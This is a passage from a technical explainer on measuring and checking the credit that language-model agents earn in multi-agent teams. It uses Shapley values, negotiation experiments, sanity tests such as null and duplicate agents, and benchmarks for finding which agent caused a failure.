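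The protection disappears if the developer rescales the Banzhaf values to pay out the whole score. With one copy, the three interchangeable agents have Banzhaf values of 15 each. Scaling these up to a total of 60 gives each agent 20, so the owner that entered the copy gets 40 again. Even without rescaling, the copy reduces the other owner's Banzhaf value from 30 to 15.

Under the Shapley value, copying an agent does not always earn its owner more. In the earlier team of one planner and two interchangeable coders, an owner of both coders would earn 20 in total, less than the 30 it would earn if the team had only one coder. A copy takes credit from agents that do the same job, but it also raises the credit of partners that every team needs.

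A developer who knows who owns each agent can avoid the problem by treating each owner as a single player, so that extra identities change nothing. An open marketplace may not have that information, and starting another copy of a language-model agent takes little effort.

### What agents agree on when they bargain

Agents can also negotiate their own shares. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained agents to do this and compared the results with Shapley values.

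In a weighted voting game, each agent has a weight and a team succeeds if its total weight reaches a threshold. An agent's bargaining power depends on which teams it can bring up to the threshold. In a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a majority needs 51, any two parties can form a government, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

The experiments had five agents, a threshold of 15 and weights drawn at random with an average of 6. Bachrach and colleagues left out games in which all five agents had equal power. In one version, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepts, the team forms and the other agents get nothing. If anyone refuses, either another randomly chosen agent makes a proposal or the game ends and nobody gets a reward. In the other version, the agents move around a grid, gather on coloured patches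 and state the share they demand. Each agent learned only from its own rewards, over 500,000 games.

#### Learned bargaining and Shapley values

In the proposal game, a trained agent playing with four others like it earned an average of 0.203 of the reward. A hand-written bot in its place earned 0.178 if it asked for shares in proportion to weight, and 0.185 if it used Shapley values. The 0.203 needs some caution, because five agents dividing one reward cannot average more than 0.2. The bots were weak opponents. They proposed to a random winning team instead of the cheapest one, and half the time they refused an offer that exactly matched the share their rule gave them.

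Across the 20 games compared, most agents' average earnings were close to their Shapley values in both versions. Part of this match may come from the choice of weights. With an average weight of 6, most trios win and most pairs do not, so many agents have similar power, and any fairly even division would be close to the Shapley values. Games with large differences in power are a harder test, and in those the agents divided the reward more equally than the Shapley value predicts.

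Bachrach and colleagues looked for the reason. A small neural network could learn to predict the Shapley values from the weights, so the calculation was not too hard for networks of this size. Giving the agents their Shapley values as an extra input did not change the pattern. The remaining explanations are the bargaining rules and the difficulty of learning while the other agents are also learning. The rules clearly affect the payoffs. If everybody knows that a round is the last, an agent should accept any positive offer, so a proposer dividing 7 units among three agents can keep 5. They also solved a version of the game with a fixed number of rounds and found that its equilibrium payoffs were correlated with the Shapley values but not equal to them.

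Position also mattered on the grid, where the agent with the largest weight earned much less when it started far from the patches, because the others had time to form a team without it. The characteristic function depends only on the weights, so it cannot predict this effect. The core gives no prediction for most of these games either, because it is empty whenever no agent is indispensable.

#### Language models that negotiate payments

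*Shapley-Coop* gives language-model agents a fixed message format for proposing payments and two sets of reasoning steps. During a task, an agent considers whether its planned action would help or harm the others, then offers or requests compensation. Afterwards, it estimates its contribution and negotiates its share.

In the first test, an escape room, one agent must pull a lever at a cost of 1 so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Neither can achieve anything alone, so the Shapley value splits the net gain of 9 into 4.5 each, and the agent that escapes should pay the other 5.5. Agents running on DeepSeek-v3 consistently failed without negotiation and occasionally succeeded with ordinary negotiation. The reasoning steps during the task were enough for them to cooperate, but the first agent to secure an agreement often took more than its share. With both sets of steps, the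 split was close to equal.

The second test is a game in which four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss. Attacking earns a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the boss's attacks earns only 0.5, so a hero that maximizes its own reward neglects the support its team needs. The paper lists the damage dealt in three battles at each of three difficulty levels. Heroes using ordinary negotiation never did enough damage to defeat the boss, while those using the full method did enough in eight of the nine battles. At the easiest level, heroes using the full method also blocked 5,100 points of damage by drawing attacks, compared with 300 under ordinary negotiation. This is good evidence that the method helped the heroes cooperate, though nine battles is a small sample.

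The evidence on fair division is weaker. The paper compares the negotiated shares with the shares expected from each hero's contribution. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, with an equal split of 25% each added for comparison.

| Difficulty | Equal split | Reasoning during the task only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Level 2 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
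| Level 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The full method came closest at every level, but at level 2 it barely beat an equal split, which needs no negotiation at all.

As with SHARP, the method's formula gives the leave-one-out difference instead of the Shapley value. It averages the agent's marginal contribution to the full team over all coalitions, but that contribution is the same for every coalition, so averaging doesn't change it. In the escape room, the formula would credit each agent with all 9 points, so the equal division must have come from the negotiation or from the models' own reasoning. The agents also estimate from the record of play what the team would have done without them, and nobody reruns the game to check.

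The last test used ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The agents negotiated their shares for two small programs, a body-mass calculator and a painting app. The paper compares each share with a range based on how much code, documentation, design and bug-fixing the role contributed. Seven of the twelve shares were inside their ranges, some of which were more than 12 percentage points wide. For the calculator, the chief technology officer and the programmer each got 25%, but their ranges were 5–11.7% and 30.9–47.1%, respectively.

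These ranges measure the amount of work, not what the team would lose without a role, so even a perfect match would not show that the shares were close to Shapley values. In the recorded arguments over the painting app, the chief executive first asked for 20% and ended with 5%, while the programmer argued for up to 40% and got 35%.

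## Checking credit scores before using them

No one knows for certain how much credit each ChatDev agent deserved, and the same is true of most real teams. A developer can still test a scoring method on made-up cases where the right credit is obvious, such as an agent that does nothing. These tests should come first, because a method that fails them needs fixing before anyone relies on its ranking. The developer can then check the method's forecasts of team performance against new runs.

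### Add a member that does nothing

One way to check credit scores is to add an agent that forwards its input unchanged, then compute the credits again. The null-player axiom requires the new agent's credit to be 0. A short script is the safest choice for this agent, because a language model asked to repeat a message may reword it. Each coalition needs separate runs with and without the new agent, since reusing one run for both guarantees a credit of 0 and tests nothing. For the planner, coder and reviewer, this means running 15 coalitions instead of 7.

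The measured credit will differ slightly from 0 because scores vary between runs. Repeating the test shows how much credit noise alone can produce. A real agent whose credit is in that range may also be contributing nothing.

A clearly positive credit usually means that coalitions broke down without the agent, for example because the next agent was waiting for its message. A persistent negative credit suggests that the agent's message distracted the others or used up their budget. Some rules give credit even to idle agents by design, such as Ding and colleagues' HIS method, which splits half of the team's value equally among all agents.

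Jiang and colleagues ended each of their four test workflows with an agent that only passed on the answer. SLIC, their transcript-reading method, gave this agent a score of 0 every time. This test is easy for SLIC because it credits new statements, and a forwarded message contains none.

### Duplicate a member

One way to test credit scores is to copy an agent, give the copy the same role, and check that the two get equal credit. The total also needs checking, because equal credits can still be wrong. For example, leave-one-out differences give two interchangeable coders 0 each.

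Jiang and colleagues duplicated every agent in their medical team and added up the copies' credits for each role. With the copies, the rank correlation between leave-one-out differences and exhaustive Shapley values fell from 0.575 to 0. They report the same figures for SLIC with and without the copies, so they probably did not rerun it on the larger team.

If the copies' credits differ, the copies may not be interchangeable. For instance, the second may read the first one's work, and then swapping their positions should swap their credits. A method that samples joining orders may have used too few samples. In a method that reads transcripts, the model may have missed one copy's part in the result. In the medical test, for example, one rubric item took 9 points off any answer that failed to oppose cannabinoid patches clearly. All three agents failed this item, so each deserved −3, but SLIC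 gave −9 to the one agent that had hedged and 0 to the others.

### Split the runs in half

A developer can check a credit ranking by dividing the tasks at random into two halves, computing the credits from each half, and comparing the two rankings. This should be repeated with several random splits. Splitting the tasks is better than splitting repeated runs of the same tasks, because it also shows whether the ranking depends on which tasks the developer chose. With three agents, Spearman's rank correlation can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), so comparing the sizes of the credits is more informative.

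Chen and colleagues measured this split-half reliability for teams of different sizes. The researchers ranked four alternative messages from the first agent rather than the agents themselves. They had the team finish the run four times from each message, then compared the ranking from two of the continuations with the ranking from the other two. The signal is the variance of the four messages' true values, and the noise is the variance of an average over four continuations.

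| Workflow | Messages per run | Split-half reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents taking two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

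Reliability was close to signal / (signal + 2 × noise) in every workflow. From the two-agent chain to the ten-agent chain, the noise roughly doubled and the signal fell by a factor of about 25, because the choice of opening message had less effect on the final answer in longer chains. By this formula, matching the two-agent chain's reliability would take about 36 continuations per message in the three-agent chain and more than 200 in the ten-agent chain. The reliability averages are probably slightly too high for all the methods, because they leave out cases where either half gave every message the same value.

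Credits computed from all the data are more reliable than those from either half. If the credits from the two halves correlate at r, the standard estimate of reliability for the full data is 2r/(1 + r), so 0.64 becomes 0.78 and 0.16 becomes 0.28.

Low reliability can mean that there are too few runs, which the developer can fix by adding more. It can also mean that the agents' credits are nearly equal, in which case the developer should treat the agents as tied. An unreliable judge adds noise too, as in Jiang and colleagues' medical test, where a judge's verdicts varied between runs.

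High reliability does not show that the credits are right. If deleting the planner's message confuses the coder, it will do so in both halves, and both rankings will contain the same error.

### Change the absent-agent rule

Recomputing the credits under another reasonable rule for absent agents, such as replacing them with a smaller model instead of removing them, helps check whether the ranking is sound. The credits may change, but the agents at the top and bottom should stay there.

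Data from Jiang and colleagues show how much the method of intervention can matter. In their medical workflow, they removed one agent at a time and, separately, made one agent at a time write seriously wrong output, which resembles replacing it with a bad agent. The table gives each agent's share of the total fall in score next to its share of the credit from SLIC.

| Agent's job | Credit | Fall after removal | Fall after serious errors |
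|---|---|---|---|
| Case facts | 39% | 15% | 33% |
| Formatting | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Risk assessment | 38% | 5% | 35% |
| Next step for the patient | 22% | 78% | 32% |
| Passing on the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removal makes the next-step agent look far more important than the others, whereas introducing serious errors makes three agents look about equally important. This is probably because later agents can work out missing facts for themselves but believe false ones. In the meeting-summary workflow, where three agents extracted separate kinds of information, each agent's share of the credit was almost the same under both interventions.

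If the ranking changes between the two rules, both calculations may still be correct, as when the planner ranked first under removal and the coder ranked first under replacement. The developer should use the rule that matches the planned decision. If no decision is planned yet, only conclusions that hold under both rules are safe.

### Predict line-ups kept out of the data

If the credits come from a fitted model of v, set aside some line-ups before fitting it and forecast their scores. Three sets are useful:

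- a random selection of line-ups
- every line-up that contains a particular pair of agents
- every line-up of one size, preferably the largest

A useful model should predict better than a simple guess, such as the average score of the other teams of that size or, for an unseen size, an additive model. Its prediction error cannot fall to zero, because the new scores are noisy too. If a team solves half of 100 tasks, its score has a standard deviation of 5 tasks from chance. If forecasts typically miss by 7 tasks, the model's own error after removing this noise is about √(49 − 25) = 4.9 tasks.

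If the model does well on the random selection and badly on the unseen size, it probably lacks interactions among larger groups. For this reason, an order-2 model forecast 125 solved tasks for a team that solves 50. If the model does badly on the unseen pair, it cannot predict how two agents will cooperate from how each works with others. Good forecasts alone do not confirm the credits, because several sets of weights can fit data from one team size equally well.

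### Remove or replace the lowest-credited member

The final check is to write down a forecast of how a change to the team will affect its performance, then make the change and run the team on new tasks. The forecast should be the leave-one-out difference, not the Shapley value, because the two can differ even when both are exact, as they do for the planner, coder and reviewer.

Removing agents with low Shapley values can still hurt a team's performance, for example when several agents are interchangeable. Suppose a team of one planner and five identical coders solves 60 tasks if it has the planner and at least one coder, and none otherwise. Each coder's Shapley value is only 2, and the team still solves all 60 tasks after losing one coder. If a developer removes all five coders because of their low values, the team loses all 60 tasks, even though those values add up to only 10. It is safer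 to remove one agent at a time and recompute the values after each change, because the last coder's value rises to 30 once the other four are gone.

Removing a single low-credit agent can also do harm. In a ten-agent team, a final checker that adds 20 tasks only when the other nine are all present has a Shapley value of 2, but removing it loses all 20 tasks. In a team of n agents, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/n to the difference the agent makes to the full team's score. If an agent never lowers any coalition's score, removing it therefore lowers the team's score by at most n times its credit, which is the size of the loss in this example.

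Replacing an agent carries a different risk, because a bad substitute can do more damage than a missing agent. Jiang and colleagues found that SLIC's credits agreed well with the damage from serious errors in their four main workflows, but not in two others they built. In one, a chain of five agents, they told one agent at a time to disrupt the work. Almost every agent lowered the score sharply, including the last two, which had low credits. In the other, several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent only merged and formatted their results. The final agent's credit was very low, but small errors in merging or formatting could ruin the answer.

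A cheap model can therefore be a poor choice for a low-credit role if the agent in that role can rewrite everyone else's work. The developer should test the replacement model itself and, where possible, use an ordinary program for the formatting. In Lu and colleagues' medical audit, replacing three agents raised the ethics score and removing three lowered it, so the effect of one kind of change doesn't reliably predict the effect of the other.

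### Choose a whole team by credit

Picking the highest-credited agents from a pool is riskier than removing one member. The clearest results come from data valuation, where the players are training examples and the score is the accuracy of the model trained on them. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values can be no better than choosing at random if nothing restricts the form of the score. It also proves that the choice is the best possible when each player has a fixed weight and the score depends only on the players' total weight and rises with it.

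Teams with specialised roles usually fall outside that class. Suppose a pool contains two interchangeable planners and three interchangeable coders, and a team solves 60 tasks if it has at least one of each and none otherwise. The Shapley values are 18 for each planner and 8 for each coder. A developer who picks the two agents with the highest values gets both planners, and that team solves no tasks. A random pair contains one of each in 6 of 10 cases and solves 36 tasks on average. A developer with a model of v should compare the model's forecasts for whole teams instead of adding up credits, and then run the few with the highest forecasts.

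### Compare the scores with human diagnoses

When a team fails, a developer can also check whether the credits point to the agent that a person would blame. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. They judged this from the records, without rerunning corrected versions.

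Recent methods look for the marked error in different ways. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors spread and uses a language model to judge which repair would have saved the run. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small statistical model on the wording of labelled failures.

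| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built team (58) | Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| | Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams (126) | Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| | Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% |

Duan and colleagues found the exact step that caused the failure in 27.1% of 218 natural failures in the TraceElephant benchmark and in 90.9% of 6,257 inserted failures in the Who&When Pro benchmark.

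*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) raised exact-step accuracy by only about 2 to 3 points over the best earlier method in each of its main tests, but used 66–90% fewer tokens. On natural failures, the best methods identify the right agent roughly two thirds of the time and the exact step a quarter to a half of the time.

The much higher figure for inserted failures may partly reflect easier test cases. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run and then inserts an error, so its labels are certain. But its runs have only about 6 records each, compared with 27 in TraceElephant, which leaves fewer places to look for the error. Inserted errors may also be easier to recognise. Guo and colleagues found that one system's logs revealed the inserted step in 636 of 811 runs, and they deleted those entries before testing.

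None of these methods computes a Shapley value, so the benchmarks do not show how well Shapley scores would work. A developer could test them by computing credit for each failed run and counting how often the lowest-credited agent is the marked one. Average credit over many tasks would be a poor substitute, because the agent that usually helps most can still cause a particular failure.

A mismatch does not always mean the credit is wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several diagnoses of a failure, each with a reason and a better action. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, also counts a predicted step as correct if it is close enough to the marked one.

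### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An idle agent gets credit | Coalitions break without it, or the rule shares credit equally | Fix the routing or change the rule |
| Copies get different credit | Different positions, too few samples or a missed source | Swap their positions, add samples or check the transcript |
| Copies all get 0 | Leave-one-out differences | Use the Shapley value or treat the copies as one player |
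| Two halves of the tasks give different rankings | Too few runs or nearly equal agents | Add runs, then treat close agents as tied |
| The ranking changes with the absent-agent rule | The rules answer different questions | Use the rule that matches the decision |
| Forecasts fail for a new team size | Missing interactions among larger groups | Run some teams of that size and refit |
| Removing several low-credit agents causes a large loss | The agents were substitutes for each other | Remove one at a time and recompute |
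| A cheap substitute in a low-credit role ruins the result | The role controls the final output | Restore the agent or restrict what the role can change |
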